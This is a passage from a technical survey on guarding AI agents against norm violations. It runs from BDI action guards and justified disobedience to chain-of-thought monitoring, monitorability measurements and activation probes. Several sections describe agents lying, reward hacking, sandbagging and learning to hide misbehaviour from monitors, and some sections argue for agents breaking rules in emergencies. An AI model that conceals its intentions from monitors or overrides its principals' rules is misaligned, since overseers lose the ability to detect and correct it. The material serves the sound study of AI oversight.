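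Blocking an action can also leave a plan half finished. Suppose the agent pays a deposit and then tries to confirm an order that exceeds its spending limit. A guard on actions blocks the confirmation, and the firm may lose the deposit. A guard at plan selection could have added up the plan's full cost and rejected it before the agent paid anything.

Plan selection is also the natural place to enforce most rational norms, since the agent forms its intentions there. A guard at this step can reject an intention that the agent believes is impossible, or a pair of intentions that it believes it can't carry out together. Like a monitor, the guard has to allow for intentions that change the beliefs they conflict with, such as the plan for a Friday delivery.

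Guards at later stages rely on the belief store, so the agent could satisfy the sincerity norm by adding "a rival offered 90" to its beliefs just before making the claim. An agent that learns might discover this trick without anyone programming it. A guard at belief update could close the loophole by accepting beliefs about rival offers only from messages that rivals have sent. But a guard that rejected unwelcome news along with unsupported claims would leave the agent acting on inaccurate beliefs.

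The guard has to be outside the agent's control, wherever it is placed. Schneider requires that the program be unable to change the guard's variables or rules, and that every relevant step pass through the guard. The second requirement can be hard to meet because a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep" in its code. The purchasing agent might state its false figure in an email, in the comment field of an order form or in an attached spreadsheet.

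### The guard as an algorithm

A simple guard on actions takes the agent's possible next steps, removes those that violate a norm and lets the agent choose from the rest:

```
function choose_step(beliefs, intentions, options, norms):
    permitted = empty list
    for each option in options:
        if option violates no norm, given beliefs and intentions:
            add option to permitted
    if permitted is not empty:
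        return the option in permitted that the agent prefers
    record which norm blocked each option
    return fallback
```

Suppose a seller asks the purchasing agent for 100 per valve. The lowest rival offer in the agent's belief store is 104. Two norms apply: the agent must not assert anything it believes is false, and it must not agree to pay more than 95. The list below gives its options in order of preference.

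| Option | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a rival offered 90 | Blocked as a lie | Blocked as a lie |
| Ask for a bulk discount | Permitted | Unavailable |
| Accept 100 | Blocked as too expensive | Blocked as too expensive |
| Result | Asks for a discount | Fallback |

In the first round, the agent would have preferred to lie, but the guard allows only the request for a discount. The seller refuses and says that 100 is the final price. In the second round, the guard blocks both remaining options and returns the fallback.

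If the firm also requires the agent to answer every quotation before it expires, a good fallback is to decline politely, which satisfies all three norms. If the guard instead does nothing and alerts someone at the firm, who might raise the limit, the guard itself causes a violation when nobody reads the alert in time. Hamlen and his co-authors hold that a mechanism enforces a rule only if it doesn't break the rule in the process. For instance, a guard that can only terminate programs can't enforce a rule against terminating. Designers can use a model checker to look for situations in which the fallback would break a norm. If no harmless fallback exists, the agent needs a ranking of violations, like the one the aircraft agent uses to choose its least bad plan.

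The guard enforces only the norms its designer has written. In the second round, the agent might tell the seller, "Several suppliers are competing for this order." If the agent believes this, the guard allows the message, even though the agent sends it to suggest that someone has offered less than 100. A norm against misleading statements would cover this case, but to apply it the guard would need to predict what the seller will infer.

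The guard may also rely on a false belief held by the agent. This doesn't matter for the norm against lying, but the spending limit concerns the actual price. If the agent misreads a price of 100 as 10, the guard will approve a purchase that exceeds the limit. For norms about the world, the guard is safer if it gets its facts from a separate source, such as the seller's quotation.

### Programmable cycles and norm-aware agents

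To place a guard between two stages of an agent's deliberation cycle, a designer needs access to that cycle. Leask and Logan (2015) note in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that BDI languages typically offer a single hard-coded deliberation strategy, perhaps with a few settings. Adding the guard in such a language means altering the interpreter.

In *Programming Agent Deliberation*, Dastani, De Boer and colleagues (2003) made the deliberation cycle programmable. The programmer writes the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in a language called 3APL, and writes the cycle in a second language whose terms refer to 3APL expressions. This second language has commands for testing the agent's state and for selecting goals, plans and rules. A programmer could therefore guard plan selection with a short piece of code that tests each candidate plan and passes only the acceptable ones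 to the selection function.

Leask and Logan's language, meta-APL, lets programmers write the deliberation strategy as part of the agent program. The main steps of the deliberation cycle appear in the agent's state, where the program's rules can read and change them. This makes it easy to add a guard, but if an agent's own rules can rewrite its deliberation, they could easily remove the guard too. The guard's code therefore needs protection from those rules.

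The choice of cycle also affects how much a guard can prevent. Dastani, Dignum and Meyer, in *Autonomy and agent deliberation*, assume that there is no single rational way to deliberate. One agent might reconsider its plans in every cycle, while another finishes each plan before choosing the next. A guard at plan selection checks the first agent in every cycle but the second only once per plan. If the seller raises the price halfway through the second agent's plan, only a guard on actions will catch the overspending.

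Other designs let the agent weigh norms against its goals. In *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012), Alechina, Dastani and Logan present N-2APL, a BDI language in which norms have deadlines and sanctions. They show that an N-2APL agent commits to plans that achieve its most important goals and obligations on time while respecting its most important prohibitions.

An agent that ranks norms and goals on one scale may break a prohibition to achieve a more important goal. Suppose a purchasing agent gives the goal of buying valves a priority of 6 and the prohibition on lying a priority of 4. If lying is the only way to get the valves, the agent will lie. If the prohibition has a priority of 9, the agent will give up the valves instead. *Normative KGP Agents* describes a similar design for agents built from knowledge, goals and plans. The programmer sets priorities that determine whether the agent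 commits to its personal goals or to those that come from norms, and can change them to produce different types of agent.

Norm-aware agents can handle conflicts that would leave a simple guard with no permitted option. However, their compliance depends on their priorities, and they may break a norm if they judge the violation worthwhile. A designer can combine the two approaches by having a guard enforce a few norms absolutely and letting the agent weigh the others.

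Weighing can also end in stalemate. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recalls Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot on Mercury. Speedy's laws rank obedience above self-protection, but the order was weakly worded, and Speedy has a stronger drive to protect itself because it is expensive. The two balance, and Speedy circles the selenium until one of the humans gets into danger, which triggers a stronger law. A strict ranking would have avoided the stalemate, but it would have sent an expensive robot into danger because of a careless order.

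### The ethical governor and the normative supervisor

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the ethical governor, a well-known check on the actions of armed military robots. It sits between the system that proposes an attack and the weapons, and applies constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may use lethal force only if at least one constraint requires it and none forbids it. The governor also weighs the expected harm to civilians before it allows an attack.

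The governor refuses force by default, so a missing prohibition does less damage than it would in the purchasing agent's guard, which permits anything no norm forbids. But even with correct rules, the governor will treat a farmer as a combatant if the robot mistakes the farmer for one.

Neufeld designed a guard for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and punishments which action to take in each state. Such an agent may have no explicit plans to inspect. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" translates information about the agent's current state and a set of norms into a defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which a general rule can give way to an exception. A theorem prover then determines which available actions comply with the norms.

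The supervisor can be used in two ways:

- **Online compliance checking:** In each state, the supervisor removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent chooses from the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor recommends a "lesser evil".
- **Norm-guided reinforcement learning:** During training, the agent has a second objective besides its task, and the supervisor's judgements determine when it receives a penalty for breaking a norm.

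Neufeld tested both methods on agents playing simple computer games under various norms. Both were effective but flawed, and they worked best together. Computer games are a favourable setting because the program can read the game's state exactly and there is little doubt about what each action does.

Training penalties and action filters complement each other. Penalties can teach an agent to avoid situations in which it will later have to break a norm. But the agent learns to weigh those penalties against its other rewards, so it may still break the norm when the reward is large enough. A filter removes forbidden actions whatever the reward, but it examines only the current state, so it may let the agent reach a state where every available action breaks a norm.

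Suppose that on Wednesday the purchasing agent promises a seller to order by Friday. No norm forbids the promise, so a filter allows it. But the firm also requires approval for every order, which takes three working days. On Friday the agent has to break either its promise or the approval rule. A guard that looked a few days ahead would have blocked the promise. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues studied guards with limited lookahead in 2015. They found that there are some norms such guards cannot enforce, even with unlimited computing power to reason about the future. The computation needed also grows quickly with each step of lookahead. If the agent has ten options at each step, looking five steps ahead means considering 100,000 sequences, even before allowing for the seller's possible replies.

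### When an agent should disobey

Even a guard that works perfectly may be undesirable, because breaking a norm is sometimes the right thing to do. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that designers can write constraints that fit every situation only for small, controlled environments, and that in other environments a rule will sometimes require the wrong action. They give two examples: a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that disobeys an order to cross at a green light because a car is about to run the red. A guard that enforced the speed limit or obedience without exception would prevent these actions.

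They are particularly concerned about regimentation of people's behaviour in digital environments, where it is technically easy. They argue that software that makes violations impossible may infringe people's rights and make society less safe. It also removes a source of information, since frequent disobedience can be a sign that a norm is badly designed.

A designer could write exceptions into the rule. For example, the taxi's guard could allow speeding whenever the agent believes that a passenger needs urgent treatment. This helps with exceptions that the designer foresees, but it makes the guard depend on another belief, which may be false, for instance because the passenger lied.

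Slavkovik and colleagues instead leave violations possible and sort them afterwards. Apart from unintentional violations, which get a milder response, they distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to save time | Penalty and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds in a medical emergency | Recorded violation, penalty waived or reduced |
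| Civil disobedience | A user openly posts banned images to protest against the ban | Penalty and a record of the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Penalty, no influence on reform |

The system still records a justified exception as a violation. The norm stays the same, and a separate enforcement policy determines whether to waive the penalty. An exception qualifies only if the agent offers a justification that is relevant, consistent with its account of events and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the agent doesn't, and no other type of violation fits, the system treats the case as direct disobedience.

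The design assumes that nobody knows the agent's internal architecture, so an agent might invent a justification afterwards. Access to its internal state would make this harder. If the taxi logged a belief about a medical emergency before it sped up, and its plan to speed refers to that belief, the justification is much more credible than a statement made after the police have stopped the car.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs and keeps reasons for an option separate from reasons against the alternative. In their example, a social media user considers openly posting breast self-examination images that the platform bans. The reasons for posting rather than obeying have a total weight of 8, and the reasons not to post have a total weight of 3, so posting is acceptable. The reasons against obeying total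 5, and the reasons for obeying total 4, so the agent concludes that it is required to post. The researchers chose these weights by hand, and if the reasons for obeying weighed 5 instead of 4, posting would be acceptable but no longer required. They present the design as a conceptual analysis and did not test an implementation.

### Which violations to make impossible

The possibility of justified disobedience is a reason to be selective about regimentation, and a sensible test is whether anyone can repair the damage if the agent breaks the norm. Suppose that the agent would break a norm without good reason in a fraction v of cases, and that each violation causes harm h that remains after any repair or compensation. In a fraction e of cases, breaking the norm would be right, and preventing the agent from doing so causes a loss l. Ignoring the cost of the guard itself, regimentation is worthwhile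 if

v × h > e × l

If the purchasing agent orders too many valves and the firm can cancel within a day, h is small. A monitor and a prompt correction are then enough, and the agent can still order more than usual when a shortage is coming. If the agent sends the firm's confidential designs to a competitor, the firm can't take them back. Because the harm is large and good reasons for sending them are rare, the guard should block the message.

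Blocking an action can cause irreparable harm too. If the guide dog's controller enforces obedience, the dog's owner may walk in front of a car. When wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing it are both serious mistakes, and there is time, the guard can hold the action and ask a person. The guide dog has no time to ask, so its designers have to leave the decision to the dog.

By this test, most rational norms don't need regimentation. If the purchasing agent intends something it believes is impossible, it can usually drop the intention in the next cycle with little harm, whereas an overly strict guard might block a reasonable plan. There is a stronger case for regimenting the norm against lying. The firm can correct a false statement about a rival's offer before the seller relies on it, but a correction may come too late once the seller has signed a contract at a lower price.

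## Reading the written reasoning of language-model agents

The guards described so far check the purchasing agent's messages against its belief store. If the firm replaces the BDI program with a language model, the nearest substitute for that store is the model's written chain of thought (CoT). Developers already use automated monitors to read it. Most of the evidence up to early 2026 was encouraging, but in tests later that year the newest models were harder to monitor this way.

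### How a monitor scores a run

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The monitor is usually a second language model. A typical check has four steps:

1. The developer writes the norm in ordinary language, such as "do not assert what you believe to be false".
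2. The monitor receives the norm, the agent's task, its reasoning and its actions.
3. The monitor returns a score, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is that the agent broke the norm.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the run, and the developer can block the action, replace it or have someone review it.

Suppose the new purchasing agent tells the seller that a rival has offered 90. In run A, the agent's reasoning includes an email in which the rival quotes that price. In run B, the agent reasons that the best rival offer is 104, but that a lower figure would put more pressure on the seller. The agent sends the same message in both runs, but a monitor that reads its reasoning might score run A at 5 and run B at 95.

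This score is a judgement and doesn't prove a violation. Unlike the monitors that Bulling and colleagues built from temporal formulas, a CoT monitor can report a violation that didn't occur, because it may misread the reasoning or the reasoning may be misleading.

The choice of threshold matters most when violations are rare. Suppose the agent lies in 100 of 10,000 negotiations. A low threshold might catch 90 of the lies but flag 5% of the honest negotiations. That would produce 495 false alarms, and fewer than one in six flags would be correct. A higher threshold might catch only 60 lies but flag just 0.5% of the honest negotiations, so more than half of the flags would be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again.

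### Why the text can reveal an intention

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, they reward the model for a correct final answer and do not grade its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and his co-authors quote models writing "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of the model's actions would show the transfer but not the reason for it.

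Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps a model can carry out before it produces the next word. To reason for more steps, it has to write text and feed it back into the first layer, so the chain of thought (CoT) serves as working memory.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may write out its reasoning. The task may be too hard to do otherwise, or the model may tend to write its reasoning out even when it could manage without. Monitoring is more dependable in the first case, since a tendency can change with training. But even a model that needs to write out its reasoning might write down only the harmless part, or use words in a sense that people can't decode.

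*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares a chain of thought (CoT) to the other intermediate representations that a neural network learns because they help produce its output. A CoT is not a transcript of the computation, and ordinary training does not require it to include what a monitor will later need.

Some omissions are harmless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the reasoning. But if the purchasing agent leaves out that the best rival offer is 104, the monitor may be unable to tell run B from run A.

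If an agent plans a lie in its written reasoning, that is good evidence of a violation, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence of compliance if the agent could have planned the lie without writing anything. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and one that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring needs to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning.

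Korbak and colleagues, researchers from several companies, universities and institutes, published a position paper in July 2025 that reports no new experiments. They asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, because a better monitor may extract more from the same text and some agents' reasoning is easier to follow. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition that includes evidence from actions and outputs.

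OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** The task has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
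- **Outcome property:** The researchers can measure some property of the output independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

They score the monitor with a metric called g-mean², which in its basic form is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of positive cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the fraction of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of lies and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and random guessing at even odds scores 0.25.

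Intervention tests need to adjust for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint accounts for 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the wrong answers. The metric should not penalise a monitor for finding no sign of the hint in the other third.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the CoT did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. More reasoning time also helped monitors more when they could read the CoT. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models shift their ethical judgements to please the user. This is a bad sign for norms about motive, since the test concerns why the model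 gave its answer.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of about 100. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) They found that a small model that reasons at length can come close to the capability of a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. They call the extra computation and the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

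Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", also helped the monitor. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before it answered, and the monitor improved less when it was given only the answer. For the purchasing agent, this suggests that its answer to whether it lied is less informative than the reasoning it writes while deciding how to reply.

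OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs. It rose in the early steps and did not fall much afterwards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested whether such early gains are general, using several model families and kinds of training task. It found that the gains depend strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

In one of OpenAI's tests of sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than one can), monitorability appeared to fall late in a run. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to a statistical error. The original analysis kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have an effect, including those where the effect was due to chance. By that stage of the run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so many of the cases the monitor "missed" were ordinary mistakes.

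Their correction splits the 30 answers collected for each problem under each condition. They use 60% to decide whether the effect is real, counting it only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 40%. This prevents the same chance variation from both qualifying a problem and inflating its score. On the sandbagging test, fewer than 10% of problems qualified after about step 600, and the researchers now treat results with so few qualifying problems as too unreliable to report.

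Few developers publish enough to compare models properly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, two for the reasoning (naturalness and faithfulness) and two for the monitor (detection and uplift). It examines disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and finds that none covers all four.

### Whether models can control what they write

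A monitor is less reliable if the agent can choose what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of this ability, called chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. The researchers paired more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model's score is the fraction of runs in which its reasoning follows the instruction.

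The 13 models scored very low, with leading models between 0.1% and 15.4%. Misunderstanding was usually not the cause, since many models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open-weight model trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

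OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said that nobody yet knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is also only a rough proxy for hiding a motive.

The result is now out of date in two respects. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase controllability, so the fall in the mathematics model was not a general rule. In December, the AI Security Institute reported that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that this is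 still hard for the models to sustain over tens of thousands of words of reasoning.

The models left information out of their written reasoning when the institute explicitly instructed them to, but the institute has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. Anwar and colleagues similarly write that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed.

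### How much models can do without writing

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts. They examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its CoT, its activations, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are "likely to erode" unless developers intervene.

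In a summary of that report, Taylor writes that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal available to monitors. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but the purchasing agent's lie is not. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, but its estimates of their likelihood and severity are based on judgement rather than measurement.

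The debate intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performed better than its predecessors but was harder to monitor. Press reports suggested that Astra was a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before writing the next word. This lets a model carry out more steps without writing them down.

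In an essay translated by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka accepted that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledged, but saw no evidence that looping was the cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, where depth is the number of steps a model can carry out in sequence before it writes the next word.

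In their November study, Pachocki and colleagues examined causes more systematically. They measured controllability and also how well models reason without writing anything down. Some architectural changes improved this ability, as did lower perplexity in the pretrained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so developers try to reduce it in every new model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of the same relationship and asked all leading developers to publish their figures.

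If lower perplexity does have this effect, monitoring may get harder even if nobody tries to change how models reason. Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies, but take the two together as evidence that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

The AI Security Institute's December report describes tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. The researchers measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest problems earlier models could solve would take about 6. These times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a deception. Still, deciding to quote a false price takes much less thought than a 40-minute competition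 problem. A monitor of the purchasing agent therefore can't assume that the agent has to write down a plan to lie, and must rely on the agent's tendency to write its plans down.

The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In simulated tests, monitors that read only actions also missed more violations by recent models than by earlier ones. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nonetheless describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm.

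### Penalising a thought and penalising an act

If training penalises an agent whenever a monitor finds that it plans to lie, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not lying or by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning. The second may be easier to learn, because the agent keeps whatever it gains from the lie.

Suppose the purchasing agent earns a reward of 10 for an honest deal and 13 for the better deal it can get by lying. The developer subtracts 5 either when the reasoning mentions a lie or when the agent lies.

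| What the agent does | Reward if the penalty is for the thought | Reward if the penalty is for the act |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 10 | 10 |
| Lies, and its reasoning says so | 8 | 8 |
| Lies, and its reasoning doesn't say so | 13 | 8 |

When training penalizes an agent for lying, honesty gets the highest reward. But if training instead penalizes the agent for mentioning its lies in its written reasoning, it pushes the agent to lie without mentioning it, because that gets the highest reward. The agent keeps lying, and the developer loses the evidence. The equivalent for the run-time monitors described earlier would be penalizing an agent for entries in its log while letting it edit the log.

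Baker and colleagues (2025) showed that a model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor could learn to keep misbehaving while showing less sign of it in its reasoning.

A penalty meant for the act itself can have the same effect. If the developer relies on the CoT monitor to detect lies, a lie that the agent leaves out of its reasoning goes unpunished and again earns 13. This problem is worse for norms about beliefs and intentions, because the reasoning may be the main evidence of a violation. One way to avoid the problem is to train the agent on negotiations in which the developer supplied all the rival offers. The developer can then check the agent's claims against those offers and penalise false claims without reading the reasoning.

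Training can also affect the reasoning when nobody grades it. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this can happen:

- A reward for short reasoning may lead the model to skip steps that a monitor needs.
- Training the model to write answers that look good may change its reasoning too, because the same parts of the network produce both.
- If developers use a monitor to find and fix tasks on which models cheat, then over many training runs they may end up selecting models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

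Some developers grade the reasoning directly. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of published training recipes, describes one in which the developers optimised the reasoning heavily against a reward model, a separate network that scores text. OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind but has graded reasoning by accident. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. The reviewer still saw a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to omit worrying thoughts, such as a goal of gaining power, from their reasoning.

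Some rewards for reasoning do no damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the output, by how they interact. If the reasoning that scores well also helps the model produce a good output, training reinforces useful and transparent text. In the purchasing example, the two rewards conflict because the output reward favours a lie and the reasoning reward discourages the agent from mentioning it. The classification predicted the effect on monitorability in experiments with two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and keeping track of coin flips.

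Korbak and his co-authors also warn against ruling out all training on the chain of thought. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of such training would make models reason more safely, and that the improvement could be worth a small loss of monitorability.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues proposed training a model's chain of thought by rewarding reasoning that carries information about what the model then does, rather than penalising bad thoughts. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for.

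The measure they use is conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X). This is how much the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already has the prompt X. To estimate it, they have the model answer each prompt x several times, which gives n pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

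Here π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability that the model gives output oᵢ after its own reasoning zᵢ. The sum averages the probability of the same output over all n chains of thought, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output.

Suppose the purchasing agent produces four chains of thought for one prompt, and after the first it writes a message claiming that a rival offered 90. If the message has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain of thought and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four chains of thought are vague remarks about getting a good price, the message may have a probability of 0.25 after each, and the reward is log 1 = 0.

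The method also caps the rewards for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, so that training concentrates on the rest. It limits how much the model can change the outputs it produces from a given chain of thought. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by inventing a code in which an innocent phrase stands for a lie.

The researchers first tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. One was a coding model that had learned to pass visible tests while failing hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. Another was a customer-service model that often denied product defects and had become less open about its strategy.

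| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solutions that passed only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service | Denials of a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

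Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers rewarded the coding model just for length, until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

Both models behaved better after training, although the researchers had not rewarded good behaviour. In the coding model, this was mainly because training shifted it towards reasoning that already led to correct programs. The monitor was therefore tested on different sets of violations before and after training, and part of its improvement may have come from there being fewer cases that were hard to detect. It still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

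In a third test, the researchers trained a model to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to read. On difficult science questions, their method recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of it.

The method also helped with models that nobody had made worse. On three collections of harmful requests, monitors read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether its response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on the first, from 68.1% to 73.4% on the second and from 64.5% to 69.8% on the third. Probes that read the model's activations improved too.

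There is less evidence that the reasoning came to influence the answer more. On a set of ethical judgements, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer's probability rose from 15% to 18%, but this increase is well within the margin of error.

Anwar and colleagues have not shown whether the gains would persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. They leave agents that take many steps to future work, because extending the method to them requires the model to score many alternative continuations. The method makes the reasoning more informative but does not ensure that a monitor will understand it.

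The reward is also limited for norms about belief, because it measures only how well the reasoning predicts the output. If the purchasing agent writes "I'll tell the seller that a rival offered 90" and then does so, its reasoning predicts the message almost perfectly in both run A and run B, so the agent can earn a high reward without writing down whether it believes the claim. A monitor would have to infer the agent's belief from the emails in its input, which show what offers the agent received but not whether it read them correctly.

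## Reading a model's activations

The purchasing agent's activations may reveal whether it believes its claim about a rival's offer even when its written reasoning doesn't, because the model may have represented the claim as false while writing the message. To check, researchers train a probe to look for a pattern in the thousands of numbers that the model computes for each word.

### From activations to a score

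The simplest kind is a linear probe. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Collect examples of text with the property and without it, such as lies and honest statements, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Call this list of numbers h.
3. Find a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, such that sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements.
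4. Score new text with the same formula.
5. Set a threshold and flag any text that scores above it.

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To choose a threshold, a developer can score honest examples from outside the training set and pick the value that 99% of the scores fall below. The probe should then raise false alarms on about 1% of similar honest text.

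Suppose h had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. In run B, where the agent lies, the activations might be (1.5, 0.5), which gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. In run A, where a rival really did offer 90, they might be (0.4, 0.8), which gives −1 and a score of 0.27. The messages are identical, but the activations differ because they also depend on the emails the model read earlier, so a threshold of 0.7 separates the two runs. A real message contains many tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own activations, so the probe has to combine the tokens' scores, for example by averaging them.

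A probe can work even when the agent writes nothing incriminating. It also adds little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the monitor. But training only makes a probe's score separate the labelled examples. If all the lies in the training set were longer than the honest statements, the probe might detect length instead of lying.

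### Probes for deception

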